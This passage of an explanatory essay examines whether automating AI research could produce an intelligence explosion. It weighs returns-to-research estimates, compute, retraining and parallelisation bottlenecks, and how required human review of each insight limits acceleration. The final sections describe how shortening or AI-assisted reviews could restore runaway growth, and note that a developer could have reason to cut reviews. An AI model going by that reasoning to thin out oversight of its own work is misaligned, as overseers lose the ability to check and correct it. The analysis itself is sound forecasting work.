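| Researchers no longer get bigger hardware with fresh, easy improvements to find | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The steps are all reasonable, but their sizes are partly guesswork, and 1.2 is close enough to 1 for that to matter. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden chose 2. Choosing 1.7 would have lowered the final figure to about 1.0. Leaving out the gains from fine-tuning and the like would have made it about 0.8.

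They estimate that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6 and conclude that progress would probably (about 60%) accelerate, at least at first. The probability follows from the range because they spread their belief evenly over it on a logarithmic scale, and 58% of that scale lies above 1. The earlier Forethought report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, likewise found that software had probably improved faster than the research effort behind it had grown, and put *r* between 0.5 and 2.

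Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill are more doubtful in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. They use growth rates at AI companies, where computing power has grown about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. If computing power counts for two thirds of research input and labour for one third, total input has grown about 3.2-fold a year, and *r* is just under 1. But in an explosion driven by software alone, computing power doesn't grow. Better AI then increases only the labour third of the input, which cuts the effective *r* to about 0.3.

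Most of the disagreement is about the size of this cut. Davidson and Houlden reduce *r* by a quarter because experiments would have to share a fixed stock of chips, whereas Ho and Whitfill reduce it by two thirds. A two-thirds cut at that step of the table would leave Davidson and Houlden with a final *r* of about 0.5 instead of 1.2. It is hard to tell from the historical data who is right, because staff and computing power grew at the same time. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

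### What an *r* of 1.2 would do

Davidson and Houlden also simulate what would happen after a company fully automates its research, replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but they expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, because duplicated work and scarce computing power greatly limit the gain. Their evidence includes a survey of five AI researchers, whose guesses for the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times.

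They then let the loop run with no new chips. Software can improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion before it reaches a ceiling, and *r* falls steadily to zero on the way there. The results are probabilities of fitting several years of AI progress, at recent rates, into a short time:

| Progress at recent rates | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
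| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. It corresponds to a thousandfold increase in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

The feedback contributes less to these results than one might expect. In the simulation, each doubling of software takes

$$2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

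times as long as the one before, where *p* measures how much extra labour helps. Their median assumptions make *p* 0.3, so an *r* of 1.2 means that each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last. Software had been doubling every three months, so after an eightfold speed-up the first doubling takes eleven days. If *r* stayed at 1.2 forever, the singularity would arrive in about eleven months.

But *r* falls as research progresses. With a ceiling forty doublings away, near the middle of their range, *r* drops below 1 after seven doublings, when progress is only about 15% faster than just after automation. The first year still brings about 25 doublings, or three years of progress at the recent rate. Nearly all of that speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, and the feedback mostly keeps rising difficulty from slowing research down again. Much faster progress would require a larger jump,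 a higher *r* or a more distant ceiling.

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers. That seems right, but the simulation does correct an easy misreading of *r*. A value slightly above 1 guarantees a singularity in the simple equation, but the growth rate barely rises over the first few doublings.

### Chips and money

AI systems could also improve chip design, for which Forethought estimates *r* separately. The estimate starts at about 5 for all hardware research inputs together, or 3 for the part due to human thinking. Better chips also allow more capable models, which raises the estimate to about 6. Forethought then lowers it to account for easy improvements running out and for physical limits, but it stays well above 1.

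The argument is simpler for chip production. Once robots can do all the factory work, including making more robots, doubling the number of robots can double output, and any improvement in robot design pushes *r* above 1.

Forethought puts the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at 50% for software, 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production. With all three together, the chance is about 90%, leaving aside any human actions that slow things down. These estimates don't cover when growth would accelerate. Chip production has the best returns but is also the slowest loop, because a chip factory takes far longer to build than software takes to rewrite.

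*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in one model of the economy. Progress in one research sector helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into Explosive Growth* gives a version of this condition in which each dollar spent on running AI models must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

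In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Software research with an *r* below 1 could therefore still be part of an explosion, since the other loops can make up the difference. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result as long as AI keeps taking over further tasks fast enough, but that is a demanding condition.

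Part of the money loop is already running. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a single AI company with better models earns more and can buy more chips and data, well before AI visibly affects national output.

### How strong is the loop today?

The values of *r* above describe research that AI has fully taken over. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of the work. Their test multiplies three quantities:

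$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\;\times\;\varepsilon_{R,C}\;\times\;\varepsilon_{C,A} \;>\; 1$$

The first factor is the return to research, measured as the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. The second is the percentage gain in research effort from a 1% gain in AI capability, and the third is the percentage gain in capability from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency. If the product of the three is above 1, AI progress can speed up without more people or chips.

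Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Judging from past models, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. So the loop sustains itself only if 4.5 extra points are enough to double research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

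They compare that with what happened at Anthropic. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is one doubling for every 8 points, or 9% per point. On these figures, the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

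Even this is probably too generous. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and they note that human labour is only part of what goes into research. They cite one estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making people four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60%, and the loop is about five times too weak. If productivity only doubles, which is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the loop is about ten times too weak.

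Other inputs point toward the opposite answer. The threefold yearly growth in efficiency is an estimate for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One 2026 estimate for the whole development process is tenfold. At that rate, the return to research roughly doubles, research effort needs to double only every 9 points, and Anthropic's reported gains would be just enough. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the entire fourfold gain came with the last ten points, the loop would already be near the threshold under the original assumptions.

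Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger. This is probably the best reading of the evidence, but it isn't secure, because it depends most on how much research effort rises with AI capability, and they say they have almost no evidence on that. They ask AI companies to publish better data, including the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems.

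### Naam's estimate and the replies

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, argued in September 2026 that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He weighs the gains from better AI against the diminishing returns he sees at every step of improving it. His range happens to match the pessimistic versions of the calculation above, in which human labour counts for only a third of research. So he and Cunningham and colleagues could agree about how the loop works and still disagree about how far it is from the threshold.

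Naam also argues that AI is further from doing research alone than benchmarks imply. In OpenAI's internal data, its models succeeded without human help 80% of the time on research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. In METR's coding tests, Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on tasks that would take a person about three hours. Naam grants that the tasks aren't comparable, but he thinks the gap is too large for that alone to explain.

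This evidence supports only part of his case. It shows that people still do much of the work in the loop, so the loop is weak today. It doesn't show how quickly returns would diminish once AI did all the work, which is what *r* describes. Today's loop could be five times too weak even if *r* would be 1.2 after full automation.

*Does It Really Matter If There's an Intelligence Explosion?*, a survey of this debate, reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion to Naam's from spending data. Each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and their economic model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This may well be true, and almost everyone in the debate accepts it, including Davidson and Houlden, but it isn't enough to rule out an explosion.

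The same survey describes two replies. METR, which examined unpublished data from Anthropic, guesses that AI caused most of the company's recent acceleration. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is much like mathematics, where models could not add reliably in 2023 and have since reportedly solved one of the field's most famous open problems. He thinks AI systems are unusually good at collecting many easy gains through persistence, and that AI research has plenty of such gains.

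Patel's comparison is a good reason not to treat today's 15 minutes as a stable limit. It is a weaker argument about *r*, because a research field uses up its easy gains. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose a training process has two parts, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that part's computing needs to zero, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. Progress could accelerate for a while and then stall, unless AI also became able to improve the other part.

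Naam also sees no acceleration yet in the overall rate of AI progress. METR's findings at Anthropic cast some doubt on that. Even if he is right, the lack of acceleration would be weak evidence, because in Burtsev's model a system can pass the threshold for self-amplification before any acceleration is visible.

### Are a million copies like a million researchers?

Every historical estimate of *r* comes from fields that grew by hiring people. Applying these estimates to AI means assuming that another copy of a model adds about as much as another person did.

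In some ways, a copy of an AI could add more than an extra human researcher. A company that hires a thousand engineers has to settle for weaker candidates, but a company that could copy its best engineer wouldn't. Copies can also specialise and learn different things after they start work. However, people with different backgrounds often make progress by disagreeing. Copies begin with the same training and blind spots, so asking one model for research ideas five times doesn't usually produce an idea five times as good.

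Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* looks at experiments with many AI agents working in parallel. More agents get through a large set of problems faster, but their advantage on harder problems often shrinks very quickly and may disappear. In Jones's equation, this would mean a lower λ for copies than for people. Since *r* is λ divided by β, halving λ would lower Davidson and Houlden's *r* from 1.2 to 0.6.

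Naam admits that there is less experimental data than he would like, and the agents in these experiments are today's models. Even so, this may be a more serious problem for the optimistic estimates than the familiar objection that ideas get harder to find, because the historical data already reflect rising difficulty but contain no information about copies.

### Does the acceleration have to last?

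The philosopher David Thorstad objects more generally that the singularity hypothesis requires growth to keep accelerating through many rounds of improvement, a strong assumption that a few years of fast progress in one field are not enough to support. The evidence on *r* supports his objection. The estimates rest on short histories and several rounds of adjustment, and in the models that use them, *r* falls as software improves.

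The best reply is to defend the weaker claim that AI progress might become several times faster for a year or two and then slow down, without anything like sustained acceleration. That is much easier to believe, and it would be nearly as alarming for people worried about safety because it would still leave little time to respond. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation with middling values, acceleration ends after seven doublings, within about three months, but the year still contains three years of progress.

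This reply succeeds against Thorstad's objection, but it makes the argument rely more on the initial jump in speed and less on *r*. The eightfold figure is based on the assumptions that 900 times as much thinking makes the whole research process eight times as fast, and that nobody stops the work to understand what the AI systems have done, check that it is safe or consider whether it is legal.

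## Which steps of AI research cannot be sped up by thinking faster?

Many calculations of the feedback loop include only research effort. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if *r* stayed at recent estimates. Their equation ignores limits on computing power and data. Even with no person involved, AI researchers would still have to test their ideas on chips, wait for training runs to finish and divide the work among themselves, and new chips would still come from factories that take years to build. All of these limits could slow growth, but not all of them would rule out a singularity.

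### Experiments need chips

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month, then gets 900 more researchers but no new chips. If every insight needs one researcher and one experiment, the extra researchers have nothing to do. Economists call inputs *complements* when more of one is of little use without more of the other. But perhaps the extra researchers could choose experiments more carefully, or learn as much from smaller ones. If that made up for the lack of new chips, researchers and chips would be *substitutes*.

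The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. The table shows research effort relative to its starting level, calculated using economists' standard formula with equal weight on researchers and chips.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 |
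| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is 0.5, research effort can never more than double, no matter how many researchers the company adds. The rows differ much less at ten times the researchers than at a thousand times, so the effects of modest staffing changes are a poor guide to the effects of full automation.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into the economists' model of new ideas to find when better software alone could produce explosive growth on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, *r* must be above 1, as usual. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of research input must be above 1, the same adjustment Ho and Whitfill made. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then a fixed team of humans could set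 off an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

A bottleneck of this kind therefore removes the singularity and also stops growth from accelerating. Once research effort reaches its ceiling, the AI workforce is like a faster human team of fixed size, and its progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how much labour and computing power OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. During that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. σ is above 1 if companies more than double the computing power they use per researcher when its relative price halves. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour and computing power strong substitutes.

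They then repeated the estimate, measuring the input by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models rather than by raw computing power. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Both estimates use the same 27 yearly observations, over which companies shifted their spending from staff towards computing power. The estimates differ in what they assume researchers need. If researchers need a certain amount of computing power, the relevant price is that of a unit of computing, which fell. Companies were then spending a growing share on something that was getting cheaper, which implies that they were substituting it for staff. If researchers instead need experiments nearly as large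 as the best current model, the relevant price rose faster than wages, because the largest training runs grew so quickly. The same shift in spending then implies that computing power and staff are complements.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, so the data can't show what happens when that number changes. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first version treats raw computing power as the input. If that were right, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed σ, but it changed σ completely.

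The limit that chips place on research effort depends heavily on how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size were good enough, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. That would raise the limit without removing it. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, the limit would keep rising, and a singularity would be possible again. More efficient algorithms wouldn't have the same effect, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion.

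Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, but small experiments may become less informative as the largest models grow. How fast extrapolation improves probably matters more here than either estimate of σ, and would be easier to measure.

Experiments also need the same chips that run the AI researchers and train the next model. Cunningham and colleagues treat these uses as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models when AI labour can replace human labour, leaves the division of chips among these uses to future research.

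### Training the next model

Some discoveries only help once a developer has trained a new model with them, and training a leading model takes about three months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, concludes that this delay wouldn't stop progress from accelerating. Developers normally use more efficient training to get a more capable model, but if efficiency doubled, they could train an equally capable model with half the computing power, in about half the time.

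The note starts from a rough estimate that software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. Halving the training time as well, so that the whole cycle runs twice as fast, requires a sixth doubling. Each doubling then takes 89% as long as the one before instead of 87%. If the first takes a month, the singularity arrives after 9.2 months instead of 7.7, or about 20% later. Retraining lengthens the wait by a larger percentage when progress would otherwise accelerate faster. If a single doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number to two and make the wait about 70% longer.

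Forethought also ran a simple simulation in which full automation arrives suddenly, before anyone has shortened the training runs, and the delays there are much longer. The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinite.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
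| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In these models, retraining slows growth but doesn't stop it, because training time can shrink without limit. As the note acknowledges, this assumes that developers can spread training across enough chips at once. But training consists largely of steps that have to wait for earlier ones. An improvement that reduces the computation in each step, but not the number of steps, might free up chips without shortening the run much.

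Ord expects training times to reach some minimum, and any minimum removes the singularity. The lower the minimum, the less it otherwise affects growth. On Forethought's median figures, training runs would shrink from 100 days to 30 after software improved roughly a thousandfold, and to one day after it improved a trillionfold. A one-month minimum could therefore slow growth quite early, while a one-day minimum would hardly matter, because a trillionfold improvement is near the middle of the range in which Davidson and Houlden expect software to reach its ceiling anyway.

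Developers can also avoid some of the delay by fine-tuning a model they already have or giving it better prompts or tools. Chan and colleagues list this as a possible workaround, but they know of no direct evidence on how much slow steps like training would hold back progress.

### Dividing up the work

A second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, whereas a second factory can double output by making the same goods as the first. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the standard models don't fully account for this difference.

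Those models account for duplicated work through the exponent λ, but every doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage, so in them a large enough group could reach any speed. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers would do it in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

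He therefore adds a quantity he calls *parallelization technology*, meaning whatever helps researchers split up work, coordinate it and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on the same project. In his model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the capacity to use them all at once.

If this capacity grows at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result still holds. If it grows somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it grows even more slowly, automation can raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely, and there is no singularity.

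A simplified model shows that even a modest limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work at once might prevent a singularity. Suppose the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software efficiency, *A*, while the number who can usefully work at once grows as *A*^*q*, with *q* below 1. The condition for a singularity then changes from *r* > 1 to *qr* > 1. With Davidson and Houlden's *r* of 1.2, *q* has to be above 0.83, so each time the number of AI researchers doubles, the number who can usefully work at once has to rise by at least 78%.

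We can't tell from past growth rates whether that is realistic. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so history contains little evidence about what happens when researchers are plentiful. In his model, an explosion on fixed inputs would still require an *r* of at least 1, but an *r* above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one.

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this could produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together, but the number would still be finite.

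In a small test reported in *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel reached given levels of performance sooner than one working alone, but they cost about $280 instead of $92, and some of their work was redundant. Trammell proposes a larger test, in which growing numbers of agents work for a fixed time on a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. This could show how many agents can work on the problem before adding more stops helping, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

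His argument applies most directly to adding researchers. Making researchers faster is different, because it saves time even when the thinking can't be split among people. Suppose a project has ten rounds, each with a day of thinking followed by a day of computing, and each round depends on the last. One researcher needs 20 days. If the thinking can't be split, a hundred researchers also need 20 days, but one researcher who thinks a hundred times as fast needs just over ten. Even infinitely fast thinking couldn't bring the total below ten days, because the computing still takes a day per round.

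The halving series assumes that researchers get faster, while the economists' model assumes that there are more of them. Smarter researchers could also help by needing fewer rounds. Trammell lists better research judgement among the gains that his limit on numbers leaves out.

### Chips take years to arrive

Better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, but this delay matters less if it happens only once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) concludes that a fixed delay of a few years between AI research and the resulting technological progress would postpone a period of very rapid progress but not prevent it. But if every hardware improvement requires another factory, the delay recurs in every cycle of improvement and rules out a singularity unless it keeps shrinking.

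A software-driven explosion could avoid this delay if the chips already installed were enough to support it. In *State of play of AI progress*, published in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, argued that they wouldn't be. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which automated research eventually speeds up AI progress a hundredfold or more. Lambert wrote that chips are so scarce inside AI companies that no company would let automated researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth. Most research computing goes to fairly predictable gains for the next model. He also thought that recent progress had followed the growth of computing power too closely to be the start of a self-sustaining loop.

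Lambert's other objection is that much of the research is messy work with data. On one of his projects, a small set of synthetic examples meant to teach a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find and doubts that systems trained to optimise narrow scores would make many like it. His doubts that AI can make discoveries look weaker than they did in 2025, given AI's reported results in mathematics. The scarcity of chips is harder to dismiss, although a company that expected large returns from automated research would have strong reason to move chips to it.

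Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), give an argument for the other side. It appeared on the blog of the group behind *AI 2027*. Ryan Greenblatt was the main author, with help from Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario. They imagine three companies that use the same total amount of computing power but have very different amounts of labour:

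| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | median at a leading company | a few of the best, mostly typical hires | among the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's fifty years represent one calendar year of work by AI researchers who think fifty times as fast as people. Greenblatt doubts that computing power alone determines progress, because SlowCorp would then achieve about as much as each of the other two companies. He guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's output in a tenth of a year or less. If having fewer, slower researchers would hold back progress that much, he argues, having more, faster ones should speed it up about as much.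 He expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about twenty times.

The second step is weaker than the first. When inputs are complements, losing labour slows research far more than adding labour speeds it up. In the formula above, with σ at 0.5, cutting the number of researchers to a tenth makes research 5.5 times slower, while multiplying it by ten makes research only 1.8 times faster. Someone could therefore consistently believe that SlowCorp would be hopeless and that AutomatedCorp would be only modestly better than NormalCorp.

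Greenblatt responds to this objection by arguing that today's balance between labour and chips is unlikely to be special, since the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. He also imagines aliens who think fifty times more slowly than humans and ask whether faster thinking would help their own companies. They would be wrong to assume that it wouldn't.

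In the LessWrong discussion of *Slow corporations*, one commenter said that computing power had grown enormously but the number of near-frontier experiments hadn't. They doubted that researchers could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on systems the size of GPT-2, which may have been too weak to show whether an idea worked. Another pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher but no time to finish a normal training run. A company that had always had those constraints would have organised its research around them and done much better, so the gap between SlowCorp and NormalCorp is a poor guide to what automation would add.

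Greenblatt made the best suggestion in the exchange. An automated company could deliberately train models about a thousand times smaller than its chips would allow, so that it could run many more experiments at close to the full size of those models. He estimated that this would set the company back by the equivalent of a little over four years of progress in algorithms, which might be worth it if research then went many times faster. If experiments and researchers are complements, this would still be a one-time gain, because the number of experiments would eventually limit progress again.

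That gain could still produce a year of very fast progress on existing chips, which is all that Greenblatt's main claim requires. Growth would keep accelerating after that only if labour kept replacing experiments. Otherwise, the long-run pace of software progress would depend on how quickly factories could deliver new chips.

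## Why does a human in the loop remove the singularity?

A delay can rule out a singularity without lasting nearly as long as the construction of a chip factory. It only has to recur with every insight. Suppose that in the opening example, a person has to spend one month on each insight, checking it and approving its use, before it can speed up any further research. The AI systems' part of the work still takes 12 months, then 6, then 3, so the steps now last 13, 7, 4, 2.5 and 1.75 months. They keep getting shorter, but none is ever shorter than a month. The time taken by the first *n* insights is

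$$t_n = 24\,(1 - 2^{-n}) + n \ \text{ months}$$

The AI work adds up to at most 24 months, however many insights there are. The human work adds a month for each insight, so the total time has no limit, and infinitely many insights can't fit into a finite period.

In the original series, research speed becomes infinite at month 24. When each insight also needs a month of human work, the third insight has only just come into use by then, and the AI systems work eight times as fast as they did at the start. By the tenth insight, the AI systems finish their part in about 17 hours, but the person still needs a month. Research speed therefore levels off at one insight a month, 13 times its starting value.

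AI working speed keeps growing, but only exponentially. Every approved insight still doubles it, so it eventually doubles every month, reaching about a thousand times its starting value at month 34 and a million times at month 44. The same systems could presumably do other work at that speed wherever nobody had to approve it.

While a person spends a month checking one insight, the systems could start on the next at their old speed. That would bring the tenth insight forward from month 34 to about month 31. But the pace would still settle at one insight a month if the person checked them one at a time. Hiring more reviewers would help only if they could finish a single review sooner by splitting it between them.

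The outcome depends heavily on how long the human step takes:

| Human time per insight | AI working speed up 1,000-fold | Up a million-fold | Limit on the rise in research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | just under 24 months | just under 24 months | no limit |
| One day | 24.3 months | 24.7 months | 366-fold |
| One month | 34 months | 44 months | 13-fold |
| Six months | 7 years | 12 years | 3-fold |

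Only the top row has a singularity, but the one-day row is almost the same in practice. If each insight counts as one doubling of software, Davidson and Houlden's assumed ceiling is 20 to 53 insights away. One-day reviews would delay reaching it by less than two months in total, while six-month reviews would delay it by 10 to 27 years. Even a one-minute review would remove the singularity, but working speed would eventually double every minute.

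### When people do a share of the work

We can also describe the human step as a share of the work. The standard result here is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about programs that can run only partly in parallel. If a fraction *f* of a job stays at its old speed and the rest becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

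$$\frac{1}{f + \frac{1-f}{s}}$$

As *s* grows, this approaches 1/*f*. If people do 5% of the research at human speed, AI systems ten times as fast make the whole process 6.9 times as fast. Systems a hundred times as fast make it 16.8 times as fast, and infinitely fast systems would make it 20 times as fast. In the example above, the person takes one of the first 13 months, so *f* is 1/13 and the limit is 13, as before.

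Other slow steps lower the total further. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives a version of the law for a job with several parts, where *w* is each part's share of the original time:

$$\frac{1}{\frac{w_1}{s_1} + \frac{w_2}{s_2} + \dots}$$

Suppose human decisions take 5% of the time and get no faster, experiments take 25% and become three times as fast, and thinking takes 70% and becomes a thousand times as fast. The whole process then becomes about 7.5 times as fast. If experiments and thinking took no time at all, it would become 20 times as fast.

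*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies Amdahl's law to human judgement in work with AI, and uses it to explain an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of insights that have to come one after another, speeding up the routine part can make research at most ten times faster. A century of progress would then take at least ten years. Doing it in five would require the insights to make up no more than 5% of the work.

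Amdahl's law assumes that nothing else can make up for the slow part. Karthik Tadepalli drops this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In his model, AI can do a share α of research tasks, and people concentrate on the rest. With unlimited AI labour, research output can rise to at most

$$(1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

times what the people could produce alone. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is zero, this is Amdahl's limit again, and a human share of 5% allows a factor of 20. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the same 5% allows a factor of about 2,200, because plentiful results on the AI's tasks partly make up for scarce results on the human ones.

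That value comes from a model of AI's effects on the wider economy, so it is weak evidence about AI research. It also fits some human steps better than others. Running more experiments might make up for choosing them less carefully, but it can't replace a required approval, so σ is zero for that step.

If insights get harder to find, requiring people to do a fixed share of the work limits progress much more than requiring a fixed amount of their time per insight. Suppose each insight takes 1.5 times as much work as the last. Without people, the singularity arrives at month 48. If people do 5% of the work at human speed, the time per insight falls from 12 months to 6.6 by the fifth insight, but then rises again, because the human part grows by half each time and AI doesn't speed it up. The tenth insight takes two years, and the twentieth would take the same staff more than a century.

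### When there is more and more to read

The work of checking can grow in the same way. In the halving series, every insight takes the same amount of AI work, so a reviewer has no more to read for the tenth insight than for the first. But real AI researchers would probably produce far more material as they became faster and more numerous.

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much more AI researchers could write than people could read. Ten thousand AI researchers, each producing a thousand tokens (words or parts of words) a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, roughly a ten-thousandth of that. If the number of AI researchers grew in line with the world's AI computing capacity, the ratio of AI writing to human reading would rise from ten thousand to about a million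 in four years.

These figures show how much research would slow down if people insisted on reading everything. They don't prove that people would otherwise lose track of the research, since the head of a laboratory doesn't read every notebook. Suppose the first review takes a month, and each doubling of AI working speed doubles the amount to read. Ten insights would then take 87 years, and working speed would rise in roughly a straight line. If each review took just one month longer than the last, ten insights would take about six and a half years and twenty would take nearly twenty, so growth would still be slower than exponential.

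Liang argues that human effort usually grows in proportion to the size of a job. People have to say what they want, divide up the work, check the results and correct mistakes, and a bigger job needs more of each. An AI agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes only 37% of hundred-step jobs without an error, so someone has to check its work regularly. A better agent needs fewer checks per step, but a job twice as long still needs twice as many checks.

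In one of Liang's simulations, a more capable agent cut human effort by more than half, but the effort still remained proportional to the size of the job. He acknowledges that this proportionality is built into his assumptions, so the simulations can't confirm it.

Adding staff would help only to a limited extent. In an illustrative example from Liang, AI cuts the human work in a large job to a tenth. The shortest time a team needs to finish the job falls only from 100 units to 55, because its members have to combine ten times as much output. The best team size drops from 100 people to 18.

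Burtsev models overloaded reviewers differently. As output rises, human review can become a bottleneck, so a smaller fraction of the possible gains reaches the next AI system. For example, if the reproduction number is 1.5 when 90% of the gains get through, it falls to 0.83 when only 50% do, and the loop no longer amplifies itself. A developer in that position would have a reason to shorten its reviews.

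### When the singularity comes back

Human reviews can get shorter without bringing back the singularity, but not if they shorten too quickly. Let *h*ₙ be the human time spent on the *n*th insight. The AI work in the halving series takes 24 months altogether, so the total time is 24 months plus all the human times. The human step therefore removes the singularity exactly when

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} h_n = \infty$$

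In other words, the human times have to fail the Zeno condition from Ord's theorem, which requires a finite sum.

If reviews take a month, then half a month, then a third of a month, and so on, their total time is infinite, so there is no singularity. But the total grows so slowly that the thousandth insight still arrives before month 32, so keeping a person in the loop forever makes almost no difference.

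If each review is shorter than the last by a fixed percentage, the total review time is finite. AI help with reviewing could easily have this effect. Even if each insight made the next review only 7% shorter, all the reviews together would take about 14 months, and the singularity would arrive around month 38. For the same reason, a shrinking human *share* of the work may not prevent a singularity. If each insight is 50% harder than the last, the total human time is finite only if the share falls by more than a third with each insight.

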